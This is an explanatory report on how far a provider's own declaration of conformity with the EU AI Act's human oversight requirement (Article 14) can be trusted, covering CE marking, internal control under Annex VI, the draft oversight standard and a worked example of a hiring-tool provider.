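# How reliable is self-assessed conformity with human oversight requirements for AI systems?

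## What it means for a provider to declare its own AI system compliant

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices, places few duties on low-risk systems, and sets its heaviest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for. Annex III lists these uses, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, which cover goods such as toys and medical devices. Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, its provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements. The provider is the company or body that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it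 into service under its own name. One of the requirements is human oversight, which means that people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use.

Under EU law, a provider shows that its high-risk AI system meets the requirements through a conformity assessment. For nearly all the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, the provider carries out this assessment itself. It checks its system, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking, and no outside organisation has to examine the system first. At that point, a hospital, an employer or a job applicant who wants to know whether a human can catch the system's mistakes has to rely on the provider's word.

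### The CE marking system

The AI Act took this arrangement from EU product law, where the letters "CE" have long appeared on toys, electrical equipment, drones and many other products. Manufacturers put the letters on their own products to declare that they meet EU rules. *CE marking*, the European Union's guidance for businesses, explains that no central EU body grants permission to use the mark, though a shopper could easily mistake it for an official seal of approval. An older brochure from the European Commission, the EU's executive, describes the manufacturer as declaring compliance "on his sole responsibility".

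The rules behind the mark date from 2008 and are called the New Legislative Framework. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes the framework's two founding texts. One contains model provisions that lawmakers copy into each product law, so that the law on toys and the law on lifts work in roughly the same way. The other covers accreditation, meaning public control over the organisations that assess products. The model provisions include eight basic assessment procedures, called modules and lettered A to H, which *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) sets out in detail. The modules differ in how much an outside body (or an accredited in-house one) takes part, and lawmakers choose among them according to how dangerous the product is. The Commission announced a revision of the framework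 for 2026, but Jacobs and colleagues point out that new modules would have no effect until lawmakers wrote them into the individual product laws.

EU product laws state requirements in general terms. At the Commission's request, European standards organisations then work out the technical detail in harmonised standards. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it enjoys a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer runs the assessment, signs the declaration and affixes the mark. Public inspectors become involved only after that. Market surveillance authorities can check products already on sale and demand the technical file, which the manufacturer must keep for at least ten years.

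Before riskier products are sold, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a state, also assesses the product or the manufacturer's quality system. The body's four-digit number then appears beside the CE letters, so people who know about the number can tell who did the assessment.

Annex V of the AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 5 EU Declaration of Conformity*, lists what a provider's declaration for an AI system must contain. The provider identifies itself and the system, and states that it issues the declaration under its sole responsibility and that the system conforms with the Act. This one statement of conformity covers human oversight along with risk management, data quality, cybersecurity and the Act's other requirements, so the provider does not sign separately for oversight.

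Under the European Commission's *Article 47*, drawing up the declaration also makes the provider legally responsible for compliance. This is useful whether or not the system complies, because an authority or a court then knows whom to pursue. A provider can be fully accountable for a declaration even if it is wrong.

CE marking also refers to the product as it was on the day it went on the market. This suits software less well than a kettle, because software often changes after it is sold. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", but when a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The original declaration can therefore cover behaviour that nobody had observed when the provider signed it.

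### Which systems the provider may assess alone

Article 43 of the Act sets the procedure for each kind of high-risk system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote part of that article. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July.

Points 2 to 8 of Annex III cover critical infrastructure, schools, hiring, policing, the courts and every other area on that list except biometrics. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of these systems "shall follow" the internal control procedure, which involves no notified body. This self-assessment is the only route the Act offers them. A provider of recruitment software could pay a consultant for a second opinion, but it could not replace internal control with an assessment by a notified body.

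The provider of a biometric system, covered by point 1, may either assess itself or go to a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts when the standards organisations do not deliver). If it has applied them only in part, or if neither exists, it must go to a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

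That condition matters now because the standards are late. The Commission asked the European standards organisations for them in May 2023. The organisations missed a first deadline of April 2025 and a second of August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. In October 2026, one harmonised standard appeared, on quality management, and the others were still in development. Unless the remaining standards or common specifications arrive in time, providers of biometric systems will have no self-assessment option.

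The provider of a hiring tool assesses its own system whether or not a standard exists. Without a standard, a face-recognition company must go to an outside assessor, while the hiring tool's provider judges compliance by its own criteria. It is hard to see why uncertainty about what compliance means should require outside review in one case and not the other, unless there are too few assessors to review both.

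The lawmakers gave a similar reason in a recital, one of the numbered explanations that precede a law's binding articles. The European Commission's *Recital 125* limits third-party assessment outside the product field "at least in an initial phase", because professional certifiers' current experience is in product safety and the risks are different in nature. Article 43 also lets the Commission move the uses in points 2 to 8 to notified bodies later. In deciding, the Commission must consider how effective internal control is at preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and whether notified bodies have the capacity. The lawmakers therefore treated the reliability of self-assessment as an open question, and made the future of the arrangement depend partly on the answer.

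For products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, the provider instead follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law, which then also covers the AI Act's requirements. If the system also falls under Annex III, the product law's procedure prevails.

Some product laws let manufacturers assess conformity themselves, without a notified body, if they apply harmonised standards. Recital 20 of the European Union's amending regulation confirms that this option remains available when the product contains a high-risk AI system. The clarification matters because an AI safety component counts as high-risk only if the product it is part of needs a third-party assessment under its own law, which seems to imply that a notified body will always be involved. To use the option under the amended Article 43, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)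 reproduces, the manufacturer must also have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight.

Jacobs and colleagues note that no conformity assessment procedure under the AI Act currently applies to the products in Section B of Annex I, such as vehicles and aircraft. The laws covering those products are meant to incorporate the Act's requirements later. The 2026 amendment moved machinery into this group, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules, with those requirements applying by 2 August 2028.

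Before any of these routes applies, the provider also decides on its own whether a system listed in Annex III is high-risk. The system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document its reasoning and register the system, but it does not have to carry out a conformity assessment or sign a declaration. Systems that providers wrongly exempt are therefore not counted among false declarations.

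### When the duties begin

Under the original Act, most of the high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, which took effect six days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The European Union attributes the delay to late standards and to national authorities being set up slowly.

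Even after those dates, declarations will accumulate slowly. A high-risk system already on the market falls under the new duties only if its design changes significantly. A system counts as already on the market if one unit of the same type and model was lawfully on sale beforehand. A company that launches a CV-screening tool in November 2027 and leaves the design alone could keep selling it to private employers for years without declaring anything. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must make them comply by 2 August 2030.

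As of December 2026, there is no body of declarations of conformity for AI systems that anyone could check against the facts. An estimate of how far to trust them has to come from similar cases, and it helps to first define exactly what to estimate.

### A measure of reliability

The reliability of a declaration, in the sense used from here on, is the share of declared systems that really comply. It is the number a buyer would want: given that the provider has signed, how likely is it that the system meets the requirements? Three other quantities determine it. Let *c* be the share of all systems that comply, *a* the share of compliant systems that providers declare, and *b* the share of non-compliant systems that providers declare anyway, by mistake or on purpose. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

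reliability = (*c* × *a*) / (*c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *b*)

An invented example shows how it behaves. Suppose that 60% of systems comply, and that providers declare 95% of the compliant ones and 80% of the non-compliant ones. Out of 100 systems, 60 comply and 57 of those get a declaration. The other 40 do not comply, and 32 of them get one too. That makes 89 declarations, of which 57 are true:

0.57 / (0.57 + 0.32) = 64%

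A system picked at random from the hundred has a 60% chance of complying. Knowing that its provider has signed a declaration of compliance raises that estimate to 64%.

The result depends on the gap between *a* and *b*. If internal checks were strict enough that providers declared only 20% of the non-compliant systems, reliability would rise to 88%. If providers declared every system, reliability would fall back to exactly 60%, and the declaration would carry no information. The second case is of some concern because a provider cannot lawfully sell a high-risk system without a declaration, so one that has already paid for development has a strong motive to sign.

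High reliability does not prove that the checking works, either. If the lax 80% stays the same but 90% of systems comply to begin with, reliability is 91%. The declaration contributes little more than one percentage point of that, and the rest comes from providers who were building compliant systems anyway.

The formula omits one point in favour of self-assessment. It takes *c* as given, but a provider that knows it will have to sign may find and repair a fault during its internal check. The duty to declare would then raise the share of compliant systems and make people safer, even if the signature did little to distinguish compliant systems from non-compliant ones.

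Some of the three inputs are harder to observe than others. Inspectors who test a random sample of declared products learn the failure rate, which is one minus reliability. To learn how much the declaration added, they would also need to know how many non-compliant products the manufacturers' own checks had held back, and those products never reach the market.

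## What the human oversight requirement asks for

The share of declared systems that actually comply is meaningful only if people can agree on which ones do. For human oversight, that agreement depends on Article 14 of the AI Act. The article's five paragraphs contain only one numerical requirement, which is that two people must check certain identifications.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

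The core duty is in paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, whose wording the 2026 amendments did not change. Providers must design high-risk systems, including with suitable interfaces, so that the systems "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" during use. Because of the word "can", a provider has to make good oversight possible but does not have to show that the staff of any particular hospital carry it out. The word "effectively" makes the duty more demanding. The Act does not define it, but in the ordinary sense, someone who watches a screen all day and misses the errors is not overseeing the system effectively.

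Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The overseer (the person who watches the system's output and intervenes) therefore has to catch the errors that data checks and accuracy testing failed to remove. These are probably harder to spot than average, since developers tend to fix the obvious ones first. The paragraph also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider of hiring software can easily foresee that a tired recruiter might approve every recommendation unread. The article does not make clear whether this counts as misuse, but if it does, the provider has to design against it.

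Paragraph 3 divides the measures between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider can build measures into the system where that is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build in a screen that withholds a result until someone has opened the case file, and require the deployer to limit how many cases one person reviews per shift. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but the paragraph does not limit how much risk a provider may leave to the deployer.

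Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider has to supply the system in such a way that they can:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system suggests
- interpret its output correctly
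- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it, using a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The item on automation bias requires only that overseers be aware of the bias, and people can be aware of a bias and still have it. A provider could argue that a warning on the login screen satisfies this clause, even if overseers read the warning and go on accepting wrong suggestions. Experiments on whether awareness helps are discussed later in this report.

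Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage against a database. Before the deployer acts on a match, two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, which include some of the most obvious users, where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

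The word "separately" makes a large difference. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If the two judge independently, both confirm a given false match in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If the second reviewer just agrees with the first, the figure stays at 20% and the second review adds no protection. Two people looking at the same blurred image also tend to make the same mistake, so even if neither defers to the other, the real figure would probably lie between 4% and 20%.

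### What the deployer has to add

The provider's declaration does not cover the deployer's duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider (or distributor) and the market surveillance authority.

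A provider might try to secure good oversight by writing staffing levels into the instructions, such as one overseer for every fifty cases a day, but it is unclear how far that would bind deployers. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, but it also preserves their freedom to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures. An employer that assigns one overseer to four hundred cases a day could cite that freedom as a reason not to follow the provider's staffing level.

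### Three kinds of claim

A provider that declares conformity with Article 14 makes three kinds of claim. The first is that a function exists, such as a stop button. The second is that the function is usable, meaning a real overseer can find it, understand it and reach it in time. The third is that oversight works, meaning overseers catch the system's errors. The usual measure is the catch rate, the share of the system's errors that the overseer notices and corrects.

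| Requirement | Kind of claim | A possible check | Who determines the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop function | Exists | Press it and see whether the system halts safely | Provider |
| Disregarding, overriding or reversing output | Exists and is usable | Time overseers while they correct a case | Provider, and the deployer's rules on who may override |
| Understanding limits, interpreting output | Usable | Ask overseers to explain sample outputs, including misleading ones | Provider's explanations and deployer's training |
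| Awareness of automation bias | Exists, if a warning is enough; works, if overseers must resist the bias | Read the warning, or plant wrong suggestions | Provider for the warning, both for the resistance |
| Two-person check | Exists and works | Try to act on an unreviewed match, then plant false ones | Provider for the lock, deployer for the reviewers |
| Effective oversight as a whole | Works | Measure the catch rate on planted errors | Both |

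An inspector can check in a few minutes whether a system has a stop button, and a different inspector would get the same answer. Testing whether the button is usable takes more effort because it requires timing people on a realistic task. But a provider can do that before selling the system, and a button that takes four menus to reach will be slow for nearly everyone.

The catch rate depends on people the provider does not employ. A provider might test its hiring tool on volunteers who spend five minutes on each application and catch 80% of the errors. If an employer then buys the tool, receives 400 applications a day and assigns one overseer who works seven hours, the overseer has 63 seconds per application. The 80% figure may be accurate for the test conditions, but the employer can learn very little from it about how many errors its own overseer will catch.

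Oversight can fail even when the provider's declaration is true, because the deployer has too few staff or discourages them from overriding the system. An experienced team can also make up for a bad interface, so that oversight works although the declaration is false. A provider can honestly declare only that oversight works under stated conditions, with a certain kind of overseer and a certain amount of time. Article 14 does not expressly require the provider to state those conditions as part of an oversight test, but a technical standard could.

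### The draft standard on oversight

A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations that the Commission asked to develop the AI standards, is preparing the draft standard prEN 18229-3. According to the consultation page of the British standards body, BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft contains both requirements and guidance, is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and applies to all sectors. The German standards body, DIN, published the English version in August 2026, and the table of contents in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows how the committee has divided the subject.

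The draft begins with risk management. One clause deals with the "reaction timeframe", presumably the time between the first sign of trouble and the harm. This could be days for a CV-screening tool, because a recruiter can reopen a rejected application, but a fraction of a second for software that balances an electricity grid. Another clause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, so the committee evidently accepts that some systems act too fast for anyone to stop. A third, on overload and conflict, seems the most relevant to the employer with one overseer and 400 applications.

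The draft then sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Retrospective review comes too late to prevent irreversible harm. Continuous monitoring relies on a person staying attentive while nothing happens. Alert-triggered intervention relies on the system detecting its own errors. If a system flags 70 of its 100 errors and the overseer corrects 90% of those, 63 errors are corrected. Training the overseer cannot raise that number above 70, because the other 30 errors never reach a person.

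DIN lists clauses on the conditions under which a provider may leave measures to the deployer, on documentation of those measures, and on "limitations on residual risk". Article 14 sets no such limits. If the draft sets a firm limit, it could be the committee's most important addition, because a provider could no longer meet the requirement by handing a dangerous system to the deployer with a long list of precautions.

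The draft has two clauses on automation bias, one on awareness and one on testing. The testing clause goes beyond the Act, which requires only awareness, and its heading is the only one in the draft that mentions a test. Together the clauses take up less than a page of the roughly 29-page draft, compared with about two pages for the rules on reviewing remote biometric identifications. A single line could set the minimum share of errors that must be caught, but less than a page leaves little room for a full test protocol that specifies how many people to recruit, how many errors to plant and what result counts as a pass.

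Four further clauses cover the intervention functions: disregard, override, reverse and safe-state transition. For example, a benefits official disregards a fraud score by deciding without it, overrides it by entering a different result, and reverses it by restoring a payment the system has already cut. Reaching a safe state can require more than switching the system off, since a system that controls a water supply may have to hand over to manual operation before it stops. These clauses mostly concern whether functions exist, which is the easiest kind of claim to put into a standard.

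The draft is more concrete about biometric identification than the Act is. It has clauses on technically preventing unreviewed identifications from being released, on keeping reviewers independent of each other, and on reviewers' competence. The independence clause addresses the gap between 4% and 20% in the example above.

None of the headings contains a number, and public commentary on the draft does not seem to report any either, such as a minimum catch rate, a maximum reaction time or a cap on cases per overseer. There has been little public discussion. BSI counts four comments on its consultation page, although other national bodies collect their own.

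### How far the standards and guidelines have got

The draft has reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies and other interested parties comment on the text. In Germany, this stage ran from 7 August to 7 October 2026, according to DIN. Two weeks after it closed, the European Parliamentary Research Service still counted the oversight standard as unfinished.

A formal vote would normally come next, but the draft may skip it. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a measure, which the two bodies call exceptional and temporary, under which a positive enquiry can be enough and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. If this applies to the oversight draft, an objection made in September that the test for automation bias was too vague might not change the first edition. Providers would probably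 be using that edition in December 2027, when the duties for Annex III systems begin.

The Commission also has to review the finished standard before citing it in the Official Journal, as it explained to the European Ombudsman, the office that investigates complaints about EU institutions. For example, CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and its citation took effect about three months later, on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which commissioned the standards, expires on 28 February 2027. Unless the oversight standard is ready by then, the Commission will presumably have to extend or replace the request.

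EN 18286 does little for oversight in the meantime. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes requirements for setting up and maintaining a quality management system, and BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) connects them to Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have such a system. A provider that follows the standard will have procedures for developing and checking its products, which may well make good oversight more likely but are not evidence that an overseer can catch a mistake.

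The ISO/IEC draft *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) went through a German enquiry that closed in February 2026. It offers guidance, and documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* by the JRC, the Commission's in-house research service. A provider could still use ideas from the draft.

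The Commission does not seem to have issued any guidelines on Article 14 as of early December 2026. It released draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*), but these only help companies work out whether a system is high-risk. *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (European Commission, 2026) leaves compliance with the requirements to later guidelines. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the draft, having a human involved does not take a system out of the high-risk category. A provider of hiring software, for example, cannot avoid Article 14 by pointing out that a recruiter makes the final decision.

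Outsiders have trouble following how the standards are developed. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission for more openness about the process. Transparency is especially important for the oversight requirement because whoever writes the test for "effective" will in practice decide much of what the word means.

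### Whether a standard can define "effective"

Some researchers doubt that a standard can do this well. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of possible tests, from checklists to experiments. With a checklist, an auditor would check whether the overseer has had adequate training, knows about the tendency to overtrust AI and has a stop button. In an experiment, overseers would monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. A checklist is cheap, but oversight that does not work can pass it. An experiment measures whether oversight works, but it is expensive and needs people who know how to run such studies, and its results may not carry over to another workplace. It is also unclear whether a provider should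 repeat the experiment after every software update or change of staff.

Langer and colleagues have other concerns that more funding would not resolve. An experiment can only count missed errors if the people running it agree on what an error is. Experts can often establish afterwards whether an X-ray was misread. Fairness is harder to judge, because it has several definitions and a system cannot satisfy all of them at once. Two experts watching a recruiter accept a shortlist could therefore disagree about whether the recruiter had missed an error. Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, since a provider can always argue afterwards that it built the best option available. They still think testing is possible, and suggest adding experiments where a checklist does not give a clear enough result.

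The committee writing the standard does not appear to have answered these doubts in public. The closest reply comes from the JRC, which set out what the standards should achieve while the committee was still drafting them. The JRC concedes that no standard can prescribe oversight measures for every system. It says a standard can still tell providers how to select, implement and test measures, with people taking part in the tests where necessary, and that others should be able to verify the outcome. In its 2025 request, the European Commission similarly asked for test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable.

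The JRC's approach requires a test with criteria, which is a good answer to the worry about context. A crash test works on new car models because it fixes the speed, the barrier and the injury limits. An equivalent test for oversight would fix the number of planted errors, the time per case and the lowest acceptable catch rate. However, the JRC's approach does not say that the standard must set the pass mark. If the final text leaves that to the provider, a company could test alert volunteers with five minutes per case, accept a 50% catch rate, and still comply with the standard.

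A standard probably can't set a single pass mark for all sectors. Missing half of the errors might be tolerable in a tool that suggests training courses to employees, but it would be alarming in one that prioritises emergency calls. A standard could at least require every provider to report its catch rate and the test conditions. A buyer could then compare two products and check whether its own staffing is similar to that in the provider's test.

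Without such a rule, the reliability of a declaration depends on which claim is being assessed. An inspector could establish what share of declared systems have a working stop button. But when the claim is that oversight works, two competent assessors could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it complies.

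## How a provider checks its own system, step by step

Under internal control, the provider decides questions on which two competent assessors might disagree. For example, a company with 60 employees might sell software for ranking job applicants. The software gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100 and shows a ranked list to the employer's recruiter, who is the overseer. It sometimes ranks a good applicant too low or a weak one too high, and the recruiter is supposed to notice.

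### Deciding whether the system is high-risk

Annex III covers recruitment, so the company's tool is high-risk unless an exception applies. Under Article 6(3), the company may decide that one does if the tool poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou (2025), in *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act*, a guide for companies, list the four cases that can qualify:

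- the system performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of something a person has already done
- it detects patterns in decision-making without influencing the human assessment
- it prepares for an assessment that a person will make.

The exception is closed to systems that profile people, and software that scores applicants from their CVs almost certainly does.

A tool is not exempt just because a recruiter makes the final choice. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, the Commission's draft focuses on how heavily the output influences which candidates advance. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* lists tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates among the draft's high-risk examples. Splitting the product in two would not exempt it either. Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines*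 explains that the draft treats AI systems that form part of a larger one as a single system, to stop providers from avoiding the rules through product design.

Other products are harder to classify. Suppose the company also sells a simple tool that copies each applicant's work history from the CV into a table. The law firm Freshfields cites converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, so this tool is probably exempt. Then the company adds a button that sorts the table by years of experience. A recruiter with 400 applications will probably start at the top and may never reach the bottom, so the button works much like a ranking. The engineers could reply that every spreadsheet can sort rows, so two honest companies could easily classify this product differently.

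Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) says that the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call for a narrow reading of the four exceptions, which supports the stricter answer. But the draft guidelines are not binding, and no final version seems to exist as of early December 2026.

There is little evidence on how consistently companies make this decision. *Self-Service or Not* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) studied 78 employees of one global company with more than 100,000 staff. Each used a web tool that turned the Act's classification rules into a series of questions. Eleven classified one of their own AI projects while the researchers watched, and the other 67 worked alone. Among those who worked alone, 21 people (31%) reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named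 the question of whether another EU product law covers their system and requires a third-party assessment. Only half of the observed employees who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool without help.

Some mistakes made systems look riskier than they were. When answering the questions about prohibited practices, several participants in the first group considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for, and often misclassified it as a result. Confusion therefore doesn't always lead providers to understate their system's risk, although commercial pressure presumably pushes them to do so.

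Schnitzer and colleagues studied what people struggle with and did not report how often they classified systems wrongly. An earlier study by Hanif and colleagues focused on accuracy, but it used a draft of the Act that lawmakers later changed. No published study seems to have given the same set of systems to several companies and compared their answers under the final law. Such a study would be cheap to run and would show how many systems are likely to escape the oversight requirement before anyone checks them.

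A provider that claims the exception still has to register the system in the EU database, according to the eAlert *Digital Omnibus on AI: the trilogue deal is done* (2026). The Commission had proposed dropping this duty, but lawmakers kept it and simplified what the provider has to enter. The provider keeps its full reasoning to itself unless an authority asks for it.

### The three checks in Annex VI

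The ranking tool is high-risk, so the company moves on to internal control. The procedure is short enough to fit on half a page. Under the AI Act's *Annex VI*, the provider has to:

1. verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17
2. examine the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements
3. verify that the design and development process and the post-market monitoring are consistent with that documentation.

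Serban and colleagues list 13 elements that Article 17 requires in a quality management system, including procedures for testing before, during and after development, and a framework that assigns responsibilities to management and staff. If the company does not fully apply harmonised standards, it must also write down how else it will meet the requirements. The ranking company might have a rule that it tests the recruiter's screen before each major release. The first check confirms that this rule exists and is adequate on paper, and the second check examines how hard the test was.

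The second check is the one that matters most for oversight. Annex IV of the Act sets out what the technical documentation must contain, including an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. The ranking company's file might look like this:

| Part of the file | What the company writes | How a weak claim could pass |
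|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Recruiters may accept a high score without reading the application | The company overlooks the opposite risk, that recruiters never open the applications at the bottom |
| Description of the screen | Recruiters can move any applicant up or down and see the main reasons for each score | Each change requires a written justification, so busy recruiters avoid making any |
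| Automation bias | A notice on the login page warns against relying too much on the ranking | The company treats the notice as proof that recruiters resist the bias |
| Test report | Twelve testers reviewed 50 applications and caught 80% of the planted errors | The testers were employees who knew that the file contained errors |
| Instructions for use | Employers should allow three minutes per application | Few customers will do so, since 400 applications would take 20 hours |

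Every entry in the middle column could be true, and people might still be unable to oversee the system effectively. Someone inside the company has to judge whether these facts support the conclusion that they can.

In a company of this size, the product manager would probably write the section on oversight, a compliance officer would review it and the managing director would sign it. The compliance officer can easily see whether the file contains a test report, but judging whether the planted errors were realistic requires knowing how the ranking goes wrong. The product team has that knowledge, but its own work is under review, and it may also be waiting to launch.

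This closeness also has advantages, because the developers know better than any outsider which applicants the software tends to misjudge, such as people returning from parental leave or people with foreign degrees. If they plant those errors in their test, it could be harder than one an outsider would design. Annex VI leaves that choice to them.

The third check compares the file with what the company did. If the test report describes version 3.0 and the company is about to sell version 3.2 with a redesigned list, a careful reviewer should notice and ask for a new test. The check is valuable because documentation often lags behind software. But a file that accurately describes an easy test still passes, because it is consistent with the design process.

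The plan for post-market monitoring, which covers the data the provider will collect once customers use the system, can have a similar weakness. The provider might promise to track how often recruiters change a ranking. Suppose they change 1% of rankings. If the software misjudges 1% of applicants, the recruiters may be catching every error. If it misjudges 10%, they are catching a tenth of the errors at best. The provider can't tell these cases apart unless it also has someone re-examine a sample of the applications whose rankings recruiters didn't change.

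### Signing and registering

After the three checks, the company draws up the declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking (which can be digital for software), and registers the tool in the EU database. Under Annex VIII of the Act, the entry includes a copy of the declaration and the instructions for use, but no test reports. A job applicant could therefore look up the company's statement that the tool complies. An employer would learn that the 80% catch rate came from twelve employees only by asking the company, and an applicant would probably never learn it.

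### No separate assessor, no required trial

Annex VI refers to "the provider" at each step without specifying who in the company should carry out the checks. The person who designed the recruiter's screen may also judge it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act's definition of testing data mentions an "independent evaluation" of the system, but this presumably means using data that played no part in training. The duty to assign responsibilities under Article 17 could lead a company to separate the two jobs, and many larger companies probably will, but a company of 60 may not have enough staff to do so.

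Annex VI does not require a trial with real overseers either. Article 9, on risk management, comes closer by requiring the provider to test a high-risk system before selling it, against metrics and thresholds set in advance. This testing must ensure that the system complies with the Act's requirements, which include human oversight, so on a strict reading the provider has to test oversight too. Article 9 also requires providers to consider the knowledge and training they can expect from the deployer, so a test that used only the provider's own engineers would be hard to defend.

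However, Article 9 does not require overseers to take part in testing. Testing in real-world conditions is optional, and the metrics and thresholds only have to be appropriate to the system's intended purpose. A company could plausibly argue that a walkthrough of the override function is appropriate.

The choice of metric alone can change the result completely. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the Act's separate requirement of "appropriate" accuracy. One example is a skin cancer app that claims 99.8% accuracy. Because melanoma is so rare, software that told every user they were healthy could score about as well. The paper identifies four choices a provider has to make: what to measure, how to balance several measures, which data to use and what score is good enough. Each involves a judgement about which errors people should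 have to tolerate.

The ranking company has to make the same choices about oversight. Suppose an employer receives 400 applications and the software misplaces ten applicants, putting two weak ones in the top 20 and eight strong ones below it. The recruiter reads only the top 20 and spots both weak applicants. The catch rate is 100% if the company counts only the errors among the applications the recruiter read, and 20% if it counts all ten. Both figures are correct, and the company chooses which one goes into the file. Choosing the more flattering figure harms the eight strong applicants whose applications nobody read.

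A harmonised standard could take this choice away from the provider. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that the standard on accuracy will do so. They expect it to describe a procedure and leave the difficult choices to providers, and ultimately to the authorities that enforce the Act. The draft standard on oversight, which belongs to the same series, has a clause on testing for automation bias. That clause might require a trial with people, because the bias is difficult to measure without them. Even then, the standard would be voluntary. The ranking company could use its own method instead and would lose only the presumption of conformity.

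### What a ready-made checklist offers

A provider without a finished standard will probably look for a list of things to check. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025), by researchers in Luxembourg and Sweden, offers one of the most detailed so far. It breaks the Act's rules for high-risk systems into 11 main requirements, 48 smaller ones and 66 verification activities, based on international standards, an auditing manual, scientific literature and other sources. Each activity is either a control, such as a procedure or safeguard that an assessor confirms is in place, or a test, which measures how the system behaves.

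Seven activities, all of them controls, cover Article 14. An assessor confirms that a person can take over from the system at any time, assesses whether operators can supervise it and intervene, and ensures that the organisation has defined its oversight arrangements. Three more cover users' informed consent, their adjustable preferences and their ability to switch AI functions on or off. The last is keeping a tamper-evident log. None mentions automation bias or involves checking how many errors overseers catch.

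The list requires more testing for technical robustness, which also has seven activities. Five of them are tests, including deliberate attacks on the system and simulated faults. Only 13 of the 66 activities on the whole list are tests, so the lack of tests for oversight partly reflects the list's general style, but the contrast with robustness is still striking. A likely reason is that engineers have established methods for stress-testing software and much less of a routine for testing the person overseeing it.

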